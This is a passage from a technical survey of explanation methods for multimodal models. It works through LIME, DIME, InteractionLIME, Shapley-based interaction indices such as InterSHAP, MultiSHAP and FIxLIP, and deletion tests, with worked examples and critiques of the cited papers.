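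2. Draw many random vectors z. For each one, remove the hidden words, paint the hidden superpixels grey, run the model and record the answer's score f(z).
3. Give each sample the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked and the original input and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit the linear model g(z) = w + Σ_i a_i z_i + Σ_j b_j z_j, where i runs over words and j over superpixels, by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

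A positive coefficient means the word or superpixel supports the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by allowing only K nonzero coefficients. They pick K features with Lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those features by least squares.

On simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, LIME found over 90% of the words that mattered. In another test, 27 graduate students examined a classifier deliberately trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After the students saw LIME's maps, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who suspected that it relied on snow rose from 12 to 25.

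### Why a linear surrogate can't contain an interaction

The surrogate g is a sum over words plus a sum over superpixels, so it is multimodally additive and its second difference is always zero, whatever model it approximates.

In the first numerical example, the model scores 0.1 with neither input, 0.3 with only the image, 0.4 with only the text and 0.9 with both. If the text is a single word, the image is a single superpixel and all four samples have equal weight, the best linear fit has an intercept of 0.025, a text coefficient of 0.45 and an image coefficient of 0.35. The text coefficient combines the text's own effect of 0.3 with half of the interaction, 0.15, and the image coefficient contains the other half. An additive model with scores of 0.025, 0.375, 0.475 and 0.825 would get exactly the same coefficients, so the coefficients alone don't distinguish the two models. The only sign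 of the interaction is the surrogate's error of 0.075 on each of the first model's scores.

One remedy is to include interactions in the surrogate. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I Trust You More?*, proposed an early method for this, aimed at cases such as double negation. DIME instead splits the model's output and then fits a linear surrogate.

### How DIME splits the output

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, write the model's logit as

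M(t, v) = UC(t, v) + MI(t, v),

where UC, the unimodal contributions, is EMAP's row mean plus column mean minus grand mean, and MI, the multimodal interactions, is whatever remains. To explain one example, DIME proceeds as follows:

1. Build EMAP's table of logits for N examples, including the one to explain.
2. Make S randomly masked copies of the example's image. Run each copy with all N texts, and put the results into a copy of the table in place of those for the unmasked image.
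3. From each altered table, compute UC for the example's own text and image, and subtract it from the logit to get MI.
4. Fit one linear model to the S values of UC and another to the S values of MI, as in LIME.

The analyst then repeats this with the text masked and the image intact. The result is four explanations, one for each modality's additive effect and one for each modality's part in the interaction.

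*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that LIME explanations are linear in the model, so the map for a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. DIME's additive image map is therefore close to the average of the ordinary LIME maps for this image over N different questions, and its interaction map is the ordinary map for the real question minus that average. This requires using the same masks throughout and skipping the Lasso step. A fraction 1/N of the interaction also ends up in the additive map, because masking the image changes the column mean for the image's own question. DIME thus automates the test of changing the question and checking whether the map changes.

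The first step takes N² runs to fill a table, which the analyst can reuse for all N examples. Explaining one modality of one example then takes S × N more runs, where S is the number of masks. With N = 50 and S = 200, the table takes 2,500 runs and each explanation takes 10,000. Recomputing the whole table for every mask would raise that to 500,000, whereas ordinary LIME takes 200. With three modalities, the first step alone takes N³ runs.

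DIME also needs a continuous score for each answer. Lyu and colleagues tried it on a model that returns only one answer by giving that answer a logit of 1 and all others −1. DIME often produced nothing meaningful because the masks didn't change the answer.

### Controlled tests of DIME

Lyu and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data. Each example consists of two random vectors, d1 and d2, with ten entries each. The label depends on whether the sum of all 20 entries plus the dot product of the vectors is positive. The correct additive explanation of the first vector is d1 itself, and the correct interaction explanation is the entry-by-entry product of d1 and d2. They trained a small network that reached 97.3% accuracy and compared explanations of the first vector with these answers on 1,000 test examples. The average correlations were:

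| Compared with | DIME, additive part | DIME, interaction part | Ordinary LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.982 | 0.027 | 0.700 |
| d2 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.006 |
| Product of d1 and d2 | −0.001 | 0.960 | 0.627 |

The results for the second vector were almost the same. With the second vector held fixed, entry i of the first contributes d1_i + d1_i d2_i. These two terms have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so a perfect explanation of their sum would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each. LIME came close to this, so it explained the network well, but it can't separate the terms. The data also suit DIME unusually well. Because the two vectors are independent, mismatched pairs are as normal as real ones, which isn't true of photographs and captions.

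The next test used two trained models, MDETR on CLEVR's rendered shapes and LXMERT on the photographs of VQA 2.0. For 100 examples from each dataset, Lyu and colleagues replaced the question with another about the same image, explained the same answer again, and measured the cosine distance between the old and new image maps. For the additive map, the distance was 0.005 on CLEVR and 0.001 on VQA 2.0. For the interaction map, it was 0.295 on CLEVR and 0.808 on VQA 2.0.

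The stability of the additive map is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the map averages over N questions and replacing one could hardly change it. The change in the interaction map is more informative, since an additive model's interaction map would be zero for both questions.

On another 100 CLEVR examples, the five largest coefficients in MDETR's interaction map for the image were on average over four times as large as those in its additive map. For text, the additive coefficients were about 60% as large as the interaction coefficients. Lyu and colleagues point out that a question alone shows what type of answer it needs, such as a number or a yes or no.

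### People using DIME

When LXMERT answers "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?", ordinary LIME highlights parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME's additive map highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table, while its interaction map highlights only the table. This suggests that the question directed the model to the right object.

To test whether such maps help people, Lyu and colleagues showed 52 of LXMERT's predictions to five annotators with some background in machine learning. The annotators judged whether each prediction came mainly from the text, mainly from the image, mainly from interactions, or from both additive effects and interactions. They saw LIME's explanations first, then DIME's. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.18 to 0.57.

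I would expect even a mediocre method to show a large gain here, because DIME's four maps correspond closely to the categories and LIME has no map for interactions at all. Everyone also saw DIME second, after thinking about the example. As in the MultiViz study of mistakes, agreement doesn't show accuracy.

In another study, annotators used DIME to judge whether LXMERT had found the parts of the image needed to answer the question. They could decide this for 118 of 140 examples, and in 69 of those the interaction map covered all the necessary parts. For the 31 wrong answers, the map covered the necessary parts fully in 10 cases, partly in 9 and not at all in 12. The published counts for the 87 correct answers are 59, 26 and 22, which add up to 107, so the 22 may be a misprint for 2. In 8 examples the model had picked out a wrong object that shared the property in question, such as a white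 cat when the question was about a dog's white paws.

### InteractionLIME's bilinear surrogate

Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, changed the surrogate instead of the output. Their method, InteractionLIME, explains a dual encoder's similarity score with

φ(z) = c + Σ_i Σ_j W_ij z_i z_j,

where i again runs over words and j over image patches. The weight W_ij counts only when word i and patch j are both visible. The method chooses W and c to minimise Σ π (f − φ)² over the masked samples. The sample weight π is the average of two cosine similarities, one between the encoder's vectors for the masked and original captions and one between those for the masked and original images. Computing it requires access to these vectors as well as the score.

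In their version for CLIP, Moeller and colleagues hid each word or patch with probability 0.3, replacing hidden patches with the image's mean colour and hidden words with padding, and drew 1,000 samples. They fitted W by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.001, and rescaled z by the square roots of the numbers of words and patches to help the fit converge.

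The method's sensitivity to these settings is unsurprising. With ten words and 200 patches, W has 2,000 entries, twice the number of samples, so many different matrices fit the samples equally well. Which one the method returns depends on the weight decay and the optimiser.

The bilinear form also has the opposite fault to LIME's, because it has no terms for single words or patches. Suppose the score is 1 when a certain patch is visible and 0 when it isn't, whatever the text. With one word and one patch, the surrogate can give one value when both are visible and another for the remaining three cases. If all four cases are weighted equally, the best-fitting values are 1 and 1/3, so W is 2/3 even though the function has no interaction. This matters for CLIP, whose scores have a sizeable additive part. A surrogate with both single and paired terms avoids the problem but needs even more coefficients.

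### What to put in place of hidden parts

All three methods explain how the model responds to masked inputs, so the choice of mask affects the result. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey, while *LIMEtree* (2020) fills each superpixel with its own mean colour. For the question "What colour is the sky?", filling with the mean colour leaves the sky blue, so the sky's coefficient would be near zero even if the model relied on it completely. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) replaces the masks with photorealistic content, which looks more natural but may add something that affects the answer. Hiding words can also change the meaning of the question, for example when the hidden word is "not".

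The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia photographs "retro". How to divide the image into superpixels is another choice, which *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats separately from the mask colour and the neighbourhood.

DIME runs most masked images with questions that belong to other images, so these inputs are unusual both because the image is masked and because the question doesn't match it.

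### How wide the neighbourhood is

The neighbourhood depends on how the analyst draws the masks as well as on σ. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes the usual method as unbiased random sampling of each superpixel's state. With 150 superpixels and an even chance of hiding each, about 95% of masks leave between 63 and 87 visible. Hardly any samples then resemble the original image, and changing σ cannot correct this because it only reweights the samples already drawn.

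Baniecki and colleagues control the width by setting the probability p that each part stays visible. They prove that if a surrogate contains single and paired terms, its best linear summary gives each part a coefficient equal to its single-term coefficient plus p times the sum of its interaction coefficients. For the product tv, the coefficients of t and v therefore both equal p, so they rise from 0.5 to 0.9 when p does, even though the function hasn't changed.

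A narrow neighbourhood also hides the interaction. A linear surrogate explains a share 2p/(1 + p) of the variance in tv, which is 67% for p = 0.5 and 95% for p = 0.9. An analyst who stays close to the original input could therefore find an excellent linear fit to a pure product.

Baniecki and colleagues found that, on CLIP, surrogates fitted with p = 0.7 ranked parts better when the test removed up to half of the input, and surrogates fitted with p = 0.3 ranked them better when it removed more. The p = 0.7 surrogates also generalized to heavily masked inputs much better than the p = 0.3 surrogates did to lightly masked ones, which is a reason to prefer a fairly high p.

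### Different maps from different runs

Because the masks are random, two runs on the same input give different coefficients. Suppose an effect of 0.6 is spread evenly over 150 superpixels, so each coefficient should be 0.004. If the model's outputs scatter around the surrogate with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1,000 masks leave each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.007. The ranking of the superpixels would then be mostly noise. Interactions make this worse because a linear surrogate can't represent them, so they add to the scatter.

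*LEMON* (2026) fits one sparse surrogate to all modalities together and reports each modality's share as well as the scores of single features. The paper lists instability as a main weakness and attributes it to the random masks and to the sparse fit, which can select different features from a correlated group each time. Its suggested remedies include using more masks, taking medians over repeated runs, and keeping features that the fit selects consistently. The simplest check for LEMON and the other methods is to repeat the explanation with new masks and report how much it changes.

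### Measuring the fit

A linear regression always returns coefficients, however badly it fits. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the masked samples and showing it to the user. The usual measure is the weighted share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − Σ π (f − g)² / Σ π (f − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the weighted mean of the model's outputs. It is best to compute this on new masks, because a surrogate with more coefficients than samples, like the InteractionLIME fit above, can match its own samples perfectly and still predict badly.

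*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) computes such a fit for every image and uses it to interpret each LIME map. DIME's tests on MDETR and LXMERT don't include this fit, so it is hard to know how many of the maps that annotators saw described the model well.

Baniecki and colleagues provide the best evidence from a multimodal model. They drew 1,000 new masks for each of 1,000 COCO image-caption pairs and compared CLIP's ranking of the masked inputs with the ranking each explanation predicted. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for the attention-based and gradient-based methods they tested. Their own surrogate, which has single and paired terms, did better, and did best when the test masks used the same p as the fit. It did worse in deletion and insertion tests as the number of patches and words grew.

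A low R² means that a linear surrogate is missing something, but not necessarily a cross-modal interaction. Interactions between two words or between two patches also lower R², and if f is a probability, its S-shaped curve alone can do so. A high R² doesn't rule out a cross-modal interaction either. In the example with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the linear surrogate explains 94% of the variance despite a second difference of 0.3. A more direct check is to fit a second surrogate that adds only word-patch product terms and measure how much better it predicts the model's outputs on new masks.

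## Interaction indices from masked inputs

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply it to a model, we treat each word and image patch as a player and define v(S) as the model's output when the features in S are visible and the rest are masked. LIME also runs the model on masked inputs, but its linear surrogate has no term for pairs of features. Game theory has an index that scores pairs directly, using second differences of v.

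### The Shapley value

The usual score for a single player is the Shapley value, from 1953. Suppose the features appear one at a time, in random order, until the whole input is visible. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output at the moment when i appears:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where n is the number of features and S runs over all sets that don't contain i. The weight in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The values of all features add up to the output for the full input minus the output for the fully masked one.

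In the first numerical example, the model scores 0.1 with neither input, 0.3 with the image, 0.4 with the text and 0.9 with both. The image adds 0.2 if it appears first and 0.5 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The text adds 0.3 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. These Shapley values are also the coefficients of the linear surrogate for this example, so they don't reveal the interaction either.

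### A modality's share of importance

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, use Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on each modality. They estimate the value of every word and patch, take absolute values, and divide the text's total by the total for text and image together. In the example above, the text's share is 0.45/0.80, or 56%. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a factor of 1/n, which cancels in the share.)

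The measure is meant not to depend on whether the model is right. LXMERT's accuracy on VQA falls to 31% without the image and to 8% without the question, but this difference reflects the task more than the model, since a question at least reveals what type of answer it needs. LXMERT's text share on VQA is a balanced 51.5%. On the correct captions in VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each image with a correct caption and a subtly wrong one, the average text share was 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. So these models don't all lean towards the same modality, contrary to what some earlier work had suggested.

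Shapley values, like Integrated Gradients, assign 0.5 each to t and v for tv (a synergy), (t + v)/2 (an additive function) and min(t + v, 1) (a redundancy). A text share near 50% therefore does not show that a model combines its inputs.

A share that changes with the caption isn't evidence of an interaction either, because even in an additive model a new caption can change the text's total and therefore the share. LXMERT's text share, for example, was 35.5% for COCO photographs with their own captions and 62.8% with random captions. The image's total, before it is converted to a share, would be more informative because in an additive model it doesn't depend on the caption.

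### From one player to two

To score a pair, replace the change that one feature makes with the second difference of two. In a context S, which is a set of other visible features, this is

Δ_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average over all contexts:

I_ij = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · Δ_ij(S).

Each context size has the same total weight, 1/(n − 1), divided equally among the contexts of that size. If the model is additive in i and j, every second difference is zero, so the index is also zero.

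For example, a model might score how well the caption "no dog" fits a picture, with the two words and the patch that shows a dog as the three players.

| Visible features | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "no" | 0 |
| "dog" | 0.1 |
| Patch | 0.1 |
| "no" and "dog" | 0.1 |
| "no" and patch | 0.1 |
| "dog" and patch | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2 |

For "dog" and the patch, the second difference is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6 when "no" is hidden and 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0 when it is visible. With three players, each context has a weight of one half, so the index is 0.3. For "no" and the patch, the second difference is 0 when "dog" is hidden and −0.6 when it is visible, so the index is −0.3. The index for the two words is also −0.3.

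Game theorists call the second difference in the empty context the Harsanyi dividend. The name doesn't apply to the interaction index or to a second difference in any other context. The dividend of "dog" and the patch is 0.6, twice their interaction index, although they don't interact at all in the full caption.

Papers also scale the index differently. Wenderoth and colleagues divide it by two, so that the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) in a table add up to the whole interaction. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) halves it in the definition but not in the estimate it computes. The formula in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) has 2·n! in the denominator as printed, which makes the index smaller by a further factor of n. For "dog" and the patch, the index is 0.3 without halving, 0.15 with halving and 0.05 with 2·n! in the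 denominator. These differences don't affect the ranking of pairs within one input, but raw scores from different papers can't be compared.

### InterSHAP: whole modalities as players

InterSHAP, by Wenderoth and colleagues, treats each modality as a single player. With two modalities, the only context is the empty one, so the unhalved index equals the second difference D, and four model runs per example are enough to compute it. InterSHAP builds a two-by-two table with D/2 in each off-diagonal cell and each modality's Shapley value minus D/2 on the diagonal. It averages this table over the dataset, takes absolute values, and reports the off-diagonal cells as a share of the total. In the first numerical example, the diagonal cells are 0.2 and 0.3 and the off-diagonal cells are 0.15 each, so InterSHAP is 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%.

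Because the averaging comes first, positive and negative interactions can cancel. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order to avoid inflated scores. They also offer a local version, which computes the share for each example separately.

The result depends heavily on the definition. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* gives a formula that leaves half of D in each modality's own contribution and then counts D/2 again as the interaction. With this formula, the same four scores would give 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. For pure synergy, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, it gives 33%, while the original definition gives 100%. The paper reports 99.7% on a synthetic XOR task, so its code may not follow the printed formula.

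Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on synthetic datasets of 20,000 examples with about 100 features per modality. They first applied it to the XOR function that produced the labels, where InterSHAP gave a score of 0.0% when one modality contained all the information and 99.7% when the label required both. For trained networks, the scores were 0.2% and 98.0%. The local version was less exact, giving 3.4% and 85.8% for the networks.

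The results are harder to interpret with more modalities. On the data that required every modality, InterSHAP fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Adding modalities changed the task. The label was positive only if exactly one modality contained a 1, so two 1s were enough to make it negative, whatever the other modalities contained. The networks also learned the task less well, and F1 fell from 94.4 to 76.4. Wenderoth and colleagues think these two changes explain the drop in InterSHAP, but they can't rule out a fault in the index, which scores only pairs of modalities.

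On real medical data, the interactions were mostly small. For networks that identified blood cells from RNA and protein data, InterSHAP was 1.9% when the network joined the modalities at the input and 0.4% when it joined them just before the output. MIMIC-III contains 36,212 intensive-care records with hourly measurements and fixed facts such as age. On this dataset, InterSHAP for predicting a group of diagnoses was 1.2% for a simple model and 6.8% for a more elaborate one. For predicting death, it was 11.0% and 12.3%. The simple model's interactions apparently didn't help it predict death, since its additive projection scored 0.8 F1 points higher than the model.

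In the glioma study's cross-attention model, the correlation between attention weights and InterSHAP across patients was only 0.12. A model that explicitly multiplied features of the two modalities had an InterSHAP of just 3.7%, so an architecture built for interactions doesn't guarantee that the trained model relies on them.

### MultiSHAP: patches and words as players

InterSHAP can't identify which word interacts with which part of the picture. MultiSHAP computes the interaction index for every pair of an image patch and a word. It paints hidden patches black and replaces hidden words with a mask token. Wang and Wang sample 128 contexts at random. For each context, they compute the second difference of every patch-word pair that the context doesn't contain, then average the results for each pair.

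The paper's text describes sampling that balances contexts of different sizes, but its printed algorithm draws every context with equal probability. This produces the Banzhaf interaction index rather than the Shapley interaction index. The two are equal for three features. With 49 patches and ten words, however, each pair has 57 other features, and about 95% of equally likely contexts leave between 21 and 36 of them visible. Shapley weights give each context size the same total weight, so nearly empty and nearly complete inputs count as much as half-masked ones.

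Wang and Wang applied MultiSHAP to ViLT on questions about photographs, to CLIP on COCO and Flickr30K captions, and to a model that diagnoses rare genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When CLIP compared a picture of a baby holding a banana with a caption about a watermelon, the word "watermelon" had strongly negative interaction scores with the banana patches. When ViLT correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", the interactions were mostly negative. Wang and Wang interpret this as the model filtering out the misleading white dog, but redundancy would also produce negative scores, so a heat map alone is not enough evidence for their interpretation.

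Wang and Wang summarise each example with a synergy ratio, the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of all absolute scores. Its mean over 500 examples was 0.515 on VQA, 0.517 on the syndromes, 0.558 on COCO and 0.537 on Flickr30K. These means are hard to interpret because sampling errors alone, scattered evenly around zero, would give 0.5. With 128 equally likely contexts, each pair gets only about 32 second differences. The ratio also measures the balance of positive and negative scores, not how much the model combines its inputs. Wang and Wang found ratios of 0.613 for a syndrome with a very distinctive face and 0.543 for one with a less distinctive face, and concluded that interactions contribute more when the face is informative. Their measure of total interaction strength would test this conclusion more directly.

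### FIxLIP: projection with pairwise terms

EMAP replaces a model with the nearest additive function over a dataset. FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, replaces it with the nearest function that has single and pairwise terms, over masked versions of one image and caption. The approximation for a set M of visible features is

g(M) = e_0 + Σ_i e_i + Σ_ij e_ij,

where the sums run over the features and pairs inside M. The coefficients minimise

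Σ_M p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|) (v(M) − g(M))².

The method weights each mask by its probability when each feature independently stays visible with probability p. In practice, it draws masks with these probabilities and fits the coefficients by ordinary least squares.

The resulting pairwise coefficients are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which average the second difference over contexts drawn with the same p. In the "no dog" example, the coefficient for "dog" and the patch is 0.6(1 − p), because "no" is hidden with probability 1 − p. The coefficient for "no" and the patch is −0.6p. With p = 0.3 they are 0.42 and −0.18, and with p = 0.7 they are 0.18 and −0.42. The coefficients therefore describe the model near the complete caption when p is high, where "no" cancels the match between "dog" and the picture, and near a blank input when p is low, where "no" is usually hidden and does not cancel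 the match.

For dual encoders, Baniecki and colleagues found a faster way to sample. They mask the image and the caption separately, encode each masked version once, and compute the similarity of every combination. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions yield a million scores from 2,000 encodings. The scores aren't independent, since each masked image appears in a thousand of them, but the estimate of the squared error remains unbiased. Running the model took less than a twentieth of the time it takes with ordinary sampling, and the whole procedure, including the fit, was about five times faster. The method works because the mask probabilities split into an image part and a text part, and nobody has shown that Shapley weights split this way.

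On 1,000 COCO pairs, FIxLIP outperformed first-order maps and XCLIP when the researchers inserted or deleted words and patches together. It also found features whose removal raised the similarity, which the gradient methods didn't. In the ImageNet test with four pictures combined into one image, the shares of the total score with the right sign were:

| Method | One object named | Two | Three | Four |
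|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (no pairs) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (integrated Jacobians) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

XCLIP is better than FIxLIP at separating several objects, probably because it estimates only cross-modal pairs. FIxLIP better predicts how the score changes when parts of the input are removed.

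The scores can reveal odd reasons for a match. In a photograph of a doll hanging between two parking meters, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the word "dollar".

### Masks and reference inputs

An interaction index describes the model's behaviour on masked inputs, some of which look nothing like its training data. In the glioma study, the cross-attention model had an InterSHAP of 3.03% when the dataset's average vector replaced a missing modality, and 3.51% when vectors were shuffled between patients. Replacing the vector with zeros gave 12.13%, and the study attributes the increase to inputs unlike any the model had seen. If so, about three quarters of the 12.13% would be an artefact of the mask.

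Filling masked patches with black can also leave the evidence in place if the question is whether a cat is black, and filling them with the mean colour can leave a hidden sky blue. A higher p in FIxLIP keeps inputs closer to the original, but every masked patch must still be filled with something.

The choice of mask may affect the ranking of scores less than their size. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) masked the inputs of a robot's control model in four ways, replacing them with an average input, grey, blur or noise. Rank correlations between the resulting Shapley values ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, and the three most important inputs overlapped by 86% to 93%.

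### Interactions of three or more features

A pairwise index has to divide interactions among three or more features between pairs. In the "no dog" example, the score of all three features together is 0.6 lower than predicted from the single and pairwise effects. The Shapley interaction index adds half of this −0.6 to each of the three pairs. As a result, "no" and the patch get −0.3, although they have no joint effect when "dog" is hidden.

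Pairwise indices can miss a larger interaction entirely. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three features is visible and 0 otherwise. For any pair, the second difference is −2 without the third feature and +2 with it, so the interaction index is zero for every pair. Scoring XOR one bit at a time fails in the same way. FIxLIP with p = 0.7 would give each pair −2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 0.8, but its approximation would still fit badly, and one could tell that something is missing only from the fit error.

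Scoring triples as well is possible in principle. For 196 patches and 30 words there are 25,425 pairs but almost 1.9 million triples.

### Cost and closed models

Computing an exact index for those 226 features would require running the model 2^226 times, or about 10^68, so every method at this level has to sample or simplify. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping only the 5,880 patch-word pairs, or first picking the 72 features with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. Both shortcuts can miss interactions. The second, for example, can drop a feature that has no effect of its own but interacts strongly with another, as each input to XOR does.

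Most of these methods need only the model's outputs:

| Method | Approximate cost for one example | Outputs alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 81 runs for 40 words and patches | Yes |
| InterSHAP, two modalities | 4 runs | Yes |
| MultiSHAP | 20,000 runs for 49 patches and ten words, without repeating any | Yes |
| FIxLIP, ordinary sampling | At least 25,652 runs to fit all terms for 196 patches and 30 words | Yes |
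| FIxLIP, cross-modal sampling | 2,000 encodings for a million scores | No, it needs separate image and text vectors |

Methods that use only a model's outputs still need a number for each masked input. Wang and Wang present MultiSHAP as suitable for closed models, but they tested it only on open ones. If a service returns only text, the analyst would have to estimate each number by repeating the run many times, which is hardly practical for MultiSHAP's 20,000 runs. It is feasible for InterSHAP, which needs only four inputs, if the analyst can blank out a whole modality. The glioma version masks vectors inside the model, so it wouldn't work through such a service. The fast form of FIxLIP could run on a closed dual encoder if the service returns the vectors.

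### Uses in 2026

Kim, Babiker and colleagues built a mixture-of-experts model in which separate subnetworks are meant to handle unique, synergistic and redundant information. To limit the number of pairs, they first select the most important words and patches with gradient-weighted attention, which requires access to the model's internals. They then estimate the interaction index using four random contexts per pair. To check the pairs, they masked 5% of those formed from the top tenth of features. On a dataset of app screens, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 48.0% when they masked the highest-scoring pairs and to 51.4% when they masked random ones. The difference between the two was only one point of F1 on film genres and practically zero on hateful tweets.

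They also propose a redundancy score, which is high when two features together add about as much as the stronger one does alone. The score is 1 for min(t + v, 1), where either input is enough. But it is also 1 when a word adds 1 and a patch has no effect, so it doesn't distinguish a redundant patch from an irrelevant one. The second difference does, since it is −1 when the patch is redundant and 0 when it is irrelevant.

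Kim and Park apply the same ideas to robots. Each player is a modality in one phase of the task, such as the wrist camera during the first movement. They replace the chosen inputs, let the simulated robot continue from the resulting state, and record whether it completes the task. In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important modality changed between phases. They measured interactions across phases by averaging second differences over 32 contexts, then re-estimated selected pairs on 32 new ones. On the new contexts, pairs chosen for positive interactions averaged +0.182, pairs chosen for negative ones −0.066, and control pairs +0.006. The evidence for synergies therefore looks solid, and the evidence for redundancies weaker. They also report that, for negatively interacting pairs, the later input helps 3.3 times as much when the earlier one is missing, though some increase follows from the definition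 of a negative second difference.

Other researchers use InterSHAP to judge training methods. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a training penalty that pushes the joint prediction to beat the average of the single-modality predictions. Its InterSHAP scores were higher than those of the method it builds on, rising from 5.2% to 10.3% on CREMA-D (emotions in acted video clips), from 4.7% to 9.2% on AVE (events in videos) and from 12.1% to 18.2% on UCF101 (human actions). Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

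A higher InterSHAP isn't an improvement in itself, since a network trained on random labels also had a high value. Chen and colleagues' result is valuable because accuracy improved, and the higher InterSHAP suggests but doesn't prove that the extra interactions produced the gains.

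## Tests that remove inputs or compare with human annotations

Researchers usually compare explanation methods by deleting the features each method ranks highest, or by checking its maps against human annotations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed deletion and insertion curves for image classifiers because they distrusted human annotations. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly highlights the road then scores badly against a box drawn around the car, but deleting the road lowers the model's confidence, which confirms the map.

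### When the text is enough

A vision-language model still has the question after the whole image is removed, whereas an image classifier has no input left. Ky and colleagues took a box that a person had drawn around a tennis racket as a perfect explanation for "Is there a tennis racket?" and hid the patches inside it first. The model's confidence barely changed. If the text alone makes the model fully confident, even a perfect explanation gets the worst possible score on this test.

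Milder redundancy also weakens the test. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 with both inputs and 0.8 with the text alone. If hiding patches only ever lowers confidence, every ranking of the patches gets an area between 0.8 and 0.9. On another question, where the text alone gives 0.1, the areas can range from 0.1 to 0.9, so a mediocre ranking on that question beats a perfect ranking on the first. Testing all methods on the same questions makes the comparison fair, but questions that the text can answer add little except noise.

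Models can often answer benchmark questions without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave six benchmarks without their images to four then-frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, though this includes lucky guesses. Accuracy fell when they were told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so even with no image, the reference input depends on the prompt's wording.

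A model can also be confident without the image even when the text doesn't contain the answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A medical language model that received only the questions scored 91.8% on the 452 where radiologists had marked the finding, because the correct answer to all 452 was yes and the model said yes to nearly everything. Blanking an image can also push a model towards one answer. When noise or a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, the multimodal models that normally use the image said no every time they answered a question about whether a finding was present. If the correct answer is no, a deletion curve could therefore stay flat even though the model had relied on the X-ray.

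Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's rather than with a blank input. The four systems that use the image changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, and 18% to 26% when it had the same label. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes whatever the input, so any heat map that attributes its answers to the X-ray is unfaithful. Swaps keep the inputs realistic, but they test the image as a whole, so they can't check how an explanation ranks its parts.

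### Agarwal's criteria

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop relying on explanations that treat each modality separately. Its main example is a system that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. Standard tools produce a heat map over hazy areas of the lungs and highlight the word "cough" in the notes. Both look sensible, but they don't show whether the model combined the X-ray with the notes or relied on "cough" alone because the word often accompanies pneumonia in the training data.

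The general argument is sound, since separate scores can be identical for a synergy, an additive function and a redundancy. The example is weaker, because a model that ignored the X-ray would have zero gradient with respect to it, and a faithful map of the X-ray alone would be blank. The misleading heat map comes from an unfaithful method or from a plotting tool that rescales tiny values to full brightness.

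Agarwal proposes three criteria. Here x is the full input, x₋ₘ is the same input with modality m blanked, and E_m is the explanation of modality m.

**Granger modality influence** requires an explanation to change when blanking its modality changes the output:

‖E_m(x) − E_m(x₋ₘ)‖ ≥ α |f(x) − f(x₋ₘ)| − β,

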